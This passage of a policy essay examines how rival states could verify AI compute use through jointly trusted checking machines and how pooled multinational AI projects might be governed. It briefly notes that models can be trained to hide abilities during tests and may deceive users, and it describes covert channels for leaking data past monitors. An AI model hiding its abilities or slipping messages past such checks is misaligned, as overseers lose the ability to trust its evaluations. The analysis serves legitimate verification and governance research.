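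Inspection can't establish that every chip is trustworthy. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it. Inspectors can take a sample apart, but they can't prove that the remaining chips are identical. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. This weakens the sampling method described earlier for chip locks, which relies on inspectors recognising an altered circuit.

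The two states could choose the facility's chips at random from ordinary stock, so that a saboteur wouldn't know which ones to alter. But if someone had altered one chip in 1,000 and the facility took 200, it would still have an 18% chance of getting at least one bad chip. Harack and colleagues think random inspection helps when a cheat has to alter a lot of hardware, but not when a single bad chip is enough to break in. Random choice also doesn't protect against a flaw the manufacturer has put in every chip.

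### Machines that check each other

Cankaya proposes that each state bring a machine it trusts and a third party bring another, so the two sides don't need to find a chip they both trust. The three machines come from different supply chains and share as little software as possible. They receive the same data and do the same calculation, and no result leaves the room unless all three agree. A rigged Chinese machine couldn't get a false "matches" result released, because the American machine would give a different answer. It could at most cause a deadlock, which would trigger an investigation.

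Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which are the hardest kind to trust. Each party therefore uses a very simple computer, built from parts it can check thoroughly, to control a powerful AI chip that it doesn't trust. The simple computer gives the chip the question that China's model received, but not the answer that China recorded. A sabotaged chip can't copy the recorded answer, so it has to do the calculation to produce the right one.

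Since the American machine will handle Chinese secrets, China needs to control everything that leaves the room. The design relies on parts simple enough for both sides to inspect. An optical splitter, for example, gives each side an identical copy of whatever passes along a cable, and can be made from two glass fibres fused together. Either side can examine one under a microscope, or take one to a laboratory without warning. Requests enter through one-way links. Before a result leaves, Chinese equipment converts it from light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at a different time. This removes any message hidden in the timing or in the light itself. Another splitter lets the American machine confirm that China hasn't changed the result.

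The room has no other connection to the outside. Sealed enclosures and filters on the power lines block stray signals, and jammers can drown out the rest. Guards and inspectors with different loyalties watch the equipment and each other. Cankaya thinks a trickle of unexplained signals is acceptable in the owner's main data centre, because it wouldn't be enough to make secret AI work worthwhile, but not in the checking room, where even a few leaked bits might matter.

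Cankaya would prefer a checking room inside each declared site, so that secrets never leave it. A few shared facilities would be easier to guard, but the data would have to travel to them. Harack and colleagues favour a site in a neutral country. Both rivals would control the building, and nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both. Each rival might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines. A cheat could use that right to interrupt a check, so the treaty would have to let the other side demand the same records again.

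### From a declaration to a verdict

These two designs can be combined to check China's declaration in a neutral country:

1. Devices on every cable leaving the cluster turn the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data. Changing the data changes the code, but the code doesn't reveal the data.
2. Both governments receive the hashes. China recomputes them to confirm that the devices have sent nothing else. It keeps the full records and a log of what it says each batch contains.
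3. American officials choose some of the hashes at random.
4. China sends the matching records to the joint facility, along with the model and the technical details needed to run it. Both governments' encryption keys lock the shipment, so neither can open it alone on the way.
5. Each of the three machines recomputes the hashes. If a record is missing or its hash is wrong, China has failed the check.
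6. Each machine reruns the model on the recorded questions and compares the answers with China's. Another program checks that the work looks like customer service.
7. The machines compare their verdicts, release only "matches" or "does not match", and erase the data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a design for the device used in the first step. Besides computing hashes, the device overwrites parts of each message's address label where someone could hide information. Some of the replacements must be random, so both governments contribute to each random number and neither can control it.

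The sixth step is hard because AI chips round off numbers as they work, and the order in which they add them can change the last digits. If the machines accept small differences, a cheat can hide data in those differences. Cankaya and Kryś's team estimate that, in the worst case, a cheat could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of 200,000 chips this way in under three days. The remedy is to record details such as the software version and the number of requests that the chips processed together, so that others can repeat the arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has done so in software for Qwen3 4B, a small model.

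### How much a match proves

If a fraction p of the records is false and the machines check n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As with the search for altered chips, inspectors who make about 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of catching a state that has falsified one record in 1,000, however many records the cluster produces. They need to find only one false record to expose the cheating.

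But one record in 1,000 is a generous allowance on a large cluster. Suppose each of 200,000 chips produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, and each token leaves in about 200 bytes of packaging. The cluster would send out a terabyte every 12.5 seconds. A stolen or forbidden one-terabyte model, disguised as customer traffic, would make up only about 0.014% of a day's output. With 3,000 checks a day, the inspectors would have about a 35% chance of catching it. They would need about 21,000 checks for a 95% chance. So the number of checks should depend on the size of the smallest thing worth smuggling.

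The checks also have to be prompt. Harack and colleagues expect the owner to prefer a delay because it eases the owner's worries about security. But late in a deal like Plan A, an intelligence explosion could be over before a monthly check took place.

A match shows that the sampled answers came from the declared model and the recorded questions, but it doesn't rule out other work whose results stayed inside the building, such as training a secret model. As an extra test, Cankaya suggests filling the machines' memory with random data, which leaves no room for a hidden model, and then asking for pieces of that data. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their storage drives.

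A match also doesn't reveal who the customers were. A government laboratory could use thousands of copies of the declared model to do forbidden AI research, and every calculation would match. Only a program that reads the conversations might detect this. Harack and colleagues also warn that their method isn't enough by itself when an AI uses outside tools such as the internet, as research agents often do. Hidden compute is a separate problem, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for it to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips.

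A "does not match" result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a faulty chip or a software bug can also cause it. If one honest record in 100,000 failed the check for technical reasons, 21,000 checks a day would produce about 77 false mismatches a year. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

Harack and colleagues suggest that people could enter the facility to examine a disputed record and send out one yes-or-no judgement, perhaps with a flag visible from outside. Because the examiners would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for several years. For the most sensitive secrets, they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

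### What exists so far

No one has yet built the complete system. Cankaya's targets for engineers are that it should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to install. Cankaya and Kryś's team think that a small group of engineers could build a demonstration of their device in a few months, with parts costing less than the labour. So far they have only simulated it, at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. They point out that other researchers have built similar traffic-cleaning devices that work at full speed.

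Harack and colleagues estimate that developing monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, and that reliable checks on data centres could be possible within a few years. They say construction of a neutral facility could plausibly start immediately, but nobody has publicly shown how to secure one against the most capable states.

Other assessments are more cautious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and urged governments to start on it early. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists small, jointly secured clusters among what still has to be built. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until research advances substantially.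 Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers could start sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work against a determined government.

Some of the pieces have had early tests. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun experiments with memory wiping. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a system that records the fine-tuning (further training) of a model and later reruns samples in trusted hardware. The system added 11% to 36% overhead to training. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it also stored 179 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training samples. These demands are tolerable for an occasional check, but a company might resist them on every training run.

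Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the joint room unnecessary. With one, China could convince the United States that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the data. In one test, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, Cankaya calculates, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips. A cluster of 200,000 chips could spare that many. But these proofs work with whole numbers, and no one has yet worked out how to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding inside one.

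### Who else could read the records?

A company's customers may have more to fear from this system than the rival government does. The rival receives only hashes, but the company has to keep the full text of every conversation for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya wants old records to stay available so that future software can find tricks that today's software misses. That would create an archive of private questions and business secrets that the owner's government could easily obtain.

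Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, vet the monitoring devices thoroughly, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. These limits are sensible, but the first doesn't help users of a popular chatbot, which runs on thousands of chips.

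Critics of Plan A make the broader complaint that its chip rules would create a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules would fall on chip factories, big buyers and data centres, much as American drug laws regulate the makers and sellers of addictive medicines. It adds that AI companies already watch their users. For example, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a user who later killed eight people in Canada.

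That is a good defence of registering chips, but it doesn't justify storing everyone's conversations. Astral Codex Ten itself notes that Plan A calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, which rules out keeping full records for later checks. One compromise would give the rival 30 days to choose its samples before companies delete everything else. Future software could then recheck only the samples.

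The verdicts could leak information too. Each side can read the other's checking programs before they run, but the United States would want to keep some tests secret so that China couldn't prepare for them. A secret test could check whether a particular official had used the chatbot and return "does not match" if so. If the facility released a separate verdict for each of 21,000 records a day, up to a megabyte could leak in a year. That is far too little to copy a model, but enough for passwords and lists of names. Releasing only one verdict a day would reduce the limit to 365 bits a year, but inspectors would learn less about what had gone wrong.

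Harack and colleagues also suggest a domestic version of the facility, which industry and civil society groups would inspect. A regulator could then show that it cannot read people's conversations. This would address people's fear of their own government more directly than any promise between rivals.

### From checking to joint research

A facility that can rerun a model can also be used to test it. American examiners could find out whether a Chinese model would help someone build a biological weapon. They wouldn't see the model's weights, and China wouldn't see their questions. The questions need to be secret because a good test of weapons knowledge reveals what the examiners know about weapons. The results might still mislead the examiners, since developers can train a model to hide its abilities during tests. Scher and Thiergart think the science of such testing is too immature for examiners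 to verify many important properties, even in a perfectly secure facility.

Joint safety research would require more openness than a check that returns only "matches" or "does not match". A scientist who finds that a model deceives its users has to find out why by reading its answers, changing its training and testing it again. The two states could begin with models whose weights are already public, or train a small one together that neither would mind the other copying. But the results might not apply to the most advanced systems, which are the ones the two states fear.

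American companies would worry about revealing training methods that keep them ahead. Chinese officials might worry about exposing military uses of their models or weaknesses in their chips. Some discoveries would be awkward for both, because a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better weapon.

Harack and colleagues think neutral data centres could eventually develop AI as well as check it. Both states would gradually move compute there in equal steps. The checking machines would be next door, so the data would never have to leave. A state that quit the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there, which would give it a reason to stay. The facility would start to resemble a large multinational AI project, and it would be much harder to guard than three server racks because visiting scientists would go home with whatever they had learned.

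## Building advanced AI on jointly owned compute

In a pooled-compute project, several states would develop AI on jointly owned chips in a neutral data centre. Its effect on an AI race would depend mostly on which states joined. If the United States, China and every other country capable of dangerous training put their large stocks of chips into one organisation, no member would have a separate project to race with. If only the United States and its allies did so, they would stop racing each other, but China would face a single opponent with more money and more chips. China might respond by working faster, spying more or considering sabotage.

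Governments already run many shared computing services, in which several countries buy a supercomputer together and each country's researchers use their share of the hours for their own work. This saves money but doesn't restrain any member, because the members keep their other chips and don't develop AI together.

### Early plans for a "CERN for AI"

Early plans often took CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so European governments paid for them together. AI chips seemed to be growing unaffordable in the same way. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that even adversaries can take part in CERN because its research has little military use. Because advanced AI has a great deal of military use, Belfield concludes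 that a joint American and Chinese project is "neither feasible nor desirable".

By contrast, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do.) The consortium's members would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any other training run above a limit, for which the paper suggested 10²⁴ operations. They would also deny AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023) combined the same consortium with a worldwide cap on compute.

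The consortium would work at one heavily guarded site with no internet connection, or in a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Singapore was one suggested location, because it has good relations with both the United States and China. The scientists would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023, try to build safer versions, and move on to more capable models only once they had shown that those versions were safe. The United States and China could sponsor the consortium together, with membership open to everyone else.

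The plan's details are out of date, as DeepSeek-V3 took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Hausenloy and colleagues also said they were not addressing whether governments would accept the ban. Still, their plan requires any country that joins to give up its own project, which is what rivals need most. They recognized that secrets are harder to keep with more members, and suggested that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the research. Countries that joined only the ban would then have to trust those doing the research, which is the problem the consortium was supposed to solve.

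### How Intelsat shared control

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, takes its model from communications satellites. In 1961 the United States was losing the space race but led in this technology. It could have built a worldwide satellite system alone, or left it to the telephone company AT&T, which already had plans for one. It chose to create an international organisation, Intelsat, because it wanted to win over developing countries in its contest with the Soviet Union.

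In August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to develop a communications satellite system. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement that set up Intelsat to own the satellites. Members contributed capital and paid user charges, and in exchange they got the service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other firms to build it. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

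Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. That gave the United States 60.1%, and the rules for admitting new members ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to America's. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. On matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

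The Europeans accepted temporary American control because they had been promised a renegotiation. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, removed COMSAT as manager by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. The United States, the leading state, therefore gave up its majority, as it had expected to when it signed the interim agreement.

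That is encouraging, but everyone had expected America's technical lead to shrink, and no country's survival depended on telephone satellites. AI might make the leader stronger every year. Its partners, like the declining state in Fearon's model, would then be renegotiating with a country that needed them less and less.

Intelsat is also much better evidence about allies than about rivals. Washington kept the negotiations away from the United Nations, partly because it feared that Moscow would stall them. In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a competing system, Intersputnik, which stayed small. Armed forces also built their own satellite networks. These other networks did Intelsat little harm, but a second project to build superintelligence might endanger the first.

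### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill draws on this history to propose a plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The plan would give other countries real influence over a few big decisions and leave the United States in charge from day to day. It is unusually concrete, although MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's introduction to the plan and several related notes, says the group has no current plans to continue the work.

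Nine countries would be founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because chipmaking depends on them. Other governments and large companies could buy in later. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories, to make Chinese membership more likely. China would not be a founder either, because the United States would presumably refuse.

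| Who holds the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that respect the training limit | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Votes are allocated by equity, except that companies and individuals get none. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

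The plan's draft treaty mentions only the requirement for two-thirds of the votes, not the rule about founders. If companies bought all of the last 23%, America would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, and could make every major decision by itself. The treaty would therefore have to include the rule about founders to give the allies a dependable say.

China would have much less influence. Even if it bought all 23%, it would need help from other members to block a major decision, and it could never stop an ordinary decision that the United States wanted. It would receive profits, some information and the right to buy advanced chips.

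#### Limits on training elsewhere

Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project, and would have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. Countries outside the project that kept to the limit would be "in good standing" and would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Any other country would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

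A country could run one large experiment after another without exceeding the limit. If 16 H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, as assumed for the MIRI draft, Horinger would take nearly five months to reach 10²⁷ and Colossus 2 about 11 days. The project could lower the limit as training methods improved, but a country outside the project would then be accepting restrictions that its rivals had written.

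The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, aiming to get far enough ahead that it could slow down when the work became dangerous. MacAskill would gladly accept AGI arriving sooner in exchange for that control. Chinese leaders might see it very differently, because they would have less time to react and no way to make the project pause. The benefits for countries in good standing are meant to reduce their incentive to race, but they might not satisfy a government that feared for its survival.

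The treaty would also be temporary, with members agreeing on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The hardest bargaining could therefore take place after the project had succeeded, with half its data centres in the United States.

#### Why Washington might agree

Allies could share the cost and contribute skilled researchers. They could also promise America the first chips off the production line and refuse to supply countries that broke the limit. If America still preferred to work alone, they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or start their own project. Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that superintelligence is near and that they will have no say in it.

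Belfield is more doubtful about an allied project without America. Such a project could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection against China, and neither Britain nor France could easily replace that protection.

### Partners or shareholders?

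Belfield's own proposal is a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading Western companies. Washington would make the final decisions. Allies would have no formal votes, but they could object or leave. The closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft for a group of countries. Their contributions determine which of three tiers they belong to, and higher tiers get more of the technology. The programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.

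The partnership would begin with a single training run and buy a larger cluster only if that went well. Later, chipmakers might sell their newest chips to the project first, and to private companies once the next generation arrived. Private companies could still legally train large models, but they would lack the latest chips, and most would find it easier to join the project.

Another approach is to have a private company develop the AI and let people and governments worldwide buy its shares. China might be allowed up to a fifth. This would be quick to arrange, since stock markets and property law already exist, and influential people in rival countries would profit from the company's success. But Chinese shareholders would depend on American courts for protection, and the US government could still forbid the company to sell its best models abroad, or seize the shares in a crisis. China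 would be giving America an asset to hold as security, with nothing comparable in return, and China would still have its own laboratories and chips.

| Design | China's position | Location of the chips | Training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Possible sponsor | One neutral site, or a few laboratories | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Intelsat for AGI | Investor with a minority vote | Half in America, half in other founding countries | Needs approval above 10²⁷ operations |
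| Belfield's partnership | Outside | United States | Allowed, but the newest chips go to the project |
| Company with worldwide shareholders | Shareholder | Wherever the company builds | Allowed |

Only the consortium would require both rivals to stop racing. The other three are easier to imagine because they would require less of the United States, but that also means they would offer China less.

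### What joint control means in practice

One government's soldiers may control a data centre that several governments own under a treaty. Designers therefore try to divide control physically, by spreading out the chips, splitting the model weights and requiring several governments to approve each large training run.

Intelsat for AGI proposes putting half of the project's compute outside the United States. That would make it harder for one country to take all of it, but it may slow training, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly. In an experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took around twice as long to train across scattered sites. Belfield would keep the clusters in America, partly for that reason and partly because one location is easier to guard.

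To protect the weights, the project would encrypt them and divide the key among the nine founders so that at least six had to agree to unlock them. For example, to let any two of three members recover the key 7, the project could take the line y = 7 + 5x and give each member one point on it: (1, 12), (2, 17) or (3, 22). Two members can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One member alone can't find the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six members, the project would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

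But chips can't run an encrypted model at a practical speed, so usable weights have to sit in the machines' memory while the project is training or using its model. Splitting the key therefore protects a stored copy far better than one in use.

The last part is consent to each training run. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training job only after every party had signed it electronically, which would in effect give each member a veto. The members could sign a hash of the program and its data so that nobody could substitute another job after the vote, but they would still have to understand what they were approving. Ansari notes that international proposals of this kind depend on technology that is not yet reliable enough for governments, including ways to measure a chip's use and prove what it has trained.

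#### If the host seizes the building

Suppose an American president sends troops into the project's data centres in the United States. If the machines are off, the troops get chips and a locked copy of the weights. The eight other founders can still unlock their own copies, because that takes only six votes, and can carry on with their half of the compute. If the machines are running, the troops may find usable weights in memory.

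Losing half the chips would not slow America much. By the AI Futures Project's rule, work that took a year with all the compute would take about 19 months with half of it. The allies would therefore have to stop the seized machines, so the plan gives the leaders of all founding countries access to kill switches.

It doesn't specify how many leaders must agree to stop the machines. At the error rates used earlier for keyholders, nine governments that could each act alone would stop the machines in about 17% of false alarms. If six had to agree, they would almost never do so. But America would not vote to stop itself, so stopping a real American seizure would take six of the other eight votes, and the vote would fall short about 20% of the time. The American troops could also look for the switches first.

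A project owned equally by America and China would need a different arrangement. Each government could hold half of a key, with both halves needed to unlock the weights, and the chips could be in a third country where neither had troops. Neither could then continue the project without the other. Either government could end the project by destroying its half of the key, although any usable copy of the weights it had already stolen would survive.

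#### If a member leaves with a copy

A member that steals the model's weights still needs chips to continue the work. Suppose a member leaves with a copy of the model when the project is one month from superintelligence, and has a tenth as much compute at home. By the same rule, it would need about five months to finish. Without the copy, starting a year behind, it would need five years.

The compute that members keep at home therefore determines how dangerous a theft would be. Five months might be enough for the others to impose sanctions, attack the site or negotiate. It would also be enough for them to panic and finish first, which would turn the project back into a race.

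### Does pooling make a promise credible?

The case for pooling as a guarantee between rivals rests on four premises:

1. Training dangerous AI takes a very large amount of compute.
2. The members have put nearly all such compute into the project, and nobody outside has enough.
3. No member can use the project's compute for a forbidden purpose without the consent of the others.
4. A member that leaves can't take enough chips, weights or knowledge to succeed alone.

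If all four premises are true, a government can believe its rival's promise not to race, because the rival lacks the means. But better training methods keep weakening the first premise, and critics have good reasons to doubt the other three.

#### One state in charge

The third premise is false if one member can decide for everybody. Belfield expects Washington to have the final say in an allied project, and under Intelsat for AGI it would have the final say on most decisions. It isn't obvious why China should find either arrangement more reassuring than a purely American project.

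Belfield replies that a joint project is bad at keeping secrets from its own members, and that this could reassure its adversaries. A president who wanted to use the AI in a surprise attack would first have to persuade allies and companies. Members would need to tell each other when a training run will start, how long it will last, how much compute it will use, and which data. They could share some of this information with the Chinese government, along with edited versions of their safety tests. The project might become the main place for arms-control inspections.

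That is an advantage over a secret national programme, particularly if Chinese leaders mainly fear a surprise. It would help much less if they feared the project's success, because good information about an opponent's training run doesn't give a country any power to stop it.

#### Spreading dangerous knowledge

Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied on the wartime atomic bomb project for Moscow, as a lasting worry in discussions of shared security. An AI project with staff from several countries would have more people to vet. Hausenloy and colleagues raise a subtler problem with their consortium. While trying to make AI safer, it might discover how to get the same ability from a much smaller model. If the method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful.

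The usual reply is to share the AI's benefits while keeping the methods secret. Members could send questions to a model without holding its weights, and only a few approved scientists would see how it worked. Those scientists would face background checks and travel restrictions, and would work in windowless rooms without personal phones. Belfield thinks these conditions would slow research and make hiring much harder.

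If China were a full member, its scientists would be entitled to learn the project's methods, so secrecy could not be the safeguard. Protection would have to come from limits on compute, because knowledge is much less dangerous when nobody has enough chips to use it outside the project. A member with hidden compute could use what it learned to compete with the project.

#### Too much power in one place

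Belfield estimates that an allied project could reduce the number of leading developers from about four to one, which would make research less varied and mean that one organisation's mistakes would affect everyone. Forethought's series suggests that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in all but name.

Forethought and Belfield both see a multinational project as safer than a monopoly held by one country. Forethought argues that each member would insist on checks and balances because it feared the others. Belfield adds that rising costs are already concentrating the work in a few companies. Neither reply gives a reason to prefer a monopoly to several well-regulated companies, and Forethought lists the concentration of power among its main hesitations.

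The project's internal rules could help. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designed safeguards for a project under the American government alone. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to refuse a new training run. Staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and the team would have to make a positive case that it was safe to proceed before moving to the next stage. Employees who disagreed could stay anonymous while someone else argued their case.

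In that design, Congress gives the board its authority and could take it away. An international treaty could make the board harder to abolish, for example by requiring six of the nine founders to agree. That would protect the board from any single government, unless that government controlled the building.

#### National projects on the side

States in joint ventures usually keep some capacity of their own. Intelsat's members went on to build domestic and regional networks, and a government that pooled its AI chips would want to keep some for defence. By the AI Futures Project's rule, a member that held back 5% of all compute would need about eight times as long as the joint project to reach the same result.

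Rivals would pool their compute to hold back, and even a slow secret project can overtake a joint project that has deliberately stopped. A margin that would be comfortable in an ordinary race therefore only gives the other members time to find the cheat.

Belfield's plan to reserve the newest chips for the project would make it hard for countries that buy from Nvidia to build advanced AI on their own. It would hinder China much less, because China has its own chipmaker in Huawei. A project that included both rivals would therefore still need the chip counts, factory inspections and searches for hidden sites that a shut-off treaty needs. The project could make such inspections easier to accept, because everyone would have a share in the result.

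### What governments share today

The largest existing example is EuroHPC, a public-private body through which European countries buy supercomputers. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) lists 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories" in EuroHPC's network, and a budget of €8.2 billion. Canada joined on 30 October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). EuroHPC's JUPITER is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, as EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports, and a second machine of the same class is due in 2027.

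EuroHPC owns its largest machines, and the EU pays up to half of what they cost. The EU gets a share of computing time equal to its share of the cost, and researchers from across the network compete for it. The host country and its partners get the rest. This way of dividing ownership is practical and has lasted through many changes of government. But members don't promise to stop training models elsewhere, and one that quit would lose only its computing time.

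The network is also too small to restrain the leaders in AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by TechSpot, said that while America was building gigawatt-scale clusters, no amount of cooperation would help without massive construction. The EU did invite bids in July for seven much larger sites, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

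Europe is moving from shared access to joint development. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory that will do open research. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts planned initial funding at more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners. The countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, work should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

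A hundred million chip-hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If they were H100s, they would have about 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and would need almost three years to reach the 10²⁷ operations at which Intelsat for AGI requires approval. The laboratory is too small to make the United States or China feel safer or more threatened, though it may produce good science and keep researchers in Europe.

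China's official proposals are also about access. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and Beijing published an action plan for the global governance of AI. The plan calls for more data centres and computing power, common technical standards, and help for developing countries that lack them. It does not propose that rival powers put their best chips under joint ownership or train their most advanced models together.

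Such an offer could still matter to China's contest with America. America once used satellites to win friends among developing countries, and China could use computing power the same way. The countries that accepted would benefit, but China would not have given up any of its ability to race America.

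## What shared nuclear and space projects show

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run the plants that could make bomb material. This was a far larger offer than China has made on AI. The Soviet Union refused it, but the Americans who designed it faced many of the problems that a joint American and Chinese AI project would face.

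### Dangerous plants in every country

The plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a panel of consultants that included the public administrator David Lilienthal and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An Atomic Development Authority would do all the dangerous work itself, including mining uranium, making plutonium and studying explosives. Countries and companies could do the safe work under licence, such as running small research reactors.

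The consultants didn't think inspectors could enforce a simple ban on bombs. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve many of the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge a country's intentions. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The consultants also expected an agency that only inspected to fall behind the science, so they wanted the Authority to do its own research.

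A pooled-compute project could copy the rule about mines by forbidding anyone else to run a cluster above a certain size. But large clusters have many more lawful uses than uranium mines had in 1946, and they are easier to split across sites. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, each enough to house part of a distributed training run. They prefer to track chips from the factory, much as the consultants wanted to control uranium from the mine.

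International ownership would not stop a government from sending troops into a plant on its own territory. The consultants admitted that the Authority's guards could be little more than a token, so they relied on where the plants were located. Because the big plants were in the United States, other countries could only trust American intentions or build their own plants in secret. The Authority would put similar plants and stockpiles in other countries until there was a balance, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have comparable ones.

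Seizing a plant would also warn the other members. According to a 1972 study for the US Congress, the Authority would keep no stock of bombs, and the consultants thought a country would need about a year to make enough to be a serious threat. One person involved in the drafting imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" throwing out the Authority's staff, after which the other members would go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant first.

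Spreading plants across countries is an idea that also works quite well for chips. Suppose the United States hosted 80% of a joint project's compute and seized that share. It would then work about 2.6 times as fast as everyone else combined, according to the AI Futures Project's rule relating compute to speed. If five countries each hosted a fifth and one seized its share, the other four together would work about 2.6 times as fast as that country, provided they could combine their chips.

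Shared computing power would not provide the year's warning expected with nuclear plants, because a host could restart training on captured chips within days. Equal shares of computing power would also be less reassuring than equal shares of nuclear plants. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of hitting back after a surprise attack. They see no similar limit to the advantage from AI, so a country that was only slightly slower than its rival might still lose badly.

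*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses preserving a balance of power with a mutual shut-off right between blocs of states. If this right were combined with dispersed sites and one member seized the machines at one site, the other members could compete using the machines elsewhere and, if the chip locks worked, shut down the seized ones.

### The veto and the order of steps

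In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch, chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission and urged it to act quickly. Baruch had softened the demand that the Authority own every mine and added swift punishment for violators. The permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union, can each veto its decisions, but under Baruch's plan none could use the veto to protect a country that had broken the agreement.

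The United States had supported the veto when governments negotiated the UN Charter, because it would not let other countries order American forces into action. Now it was asking the Soviet Union, which could expect to lose most votes, to give up the same protection. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, refused.

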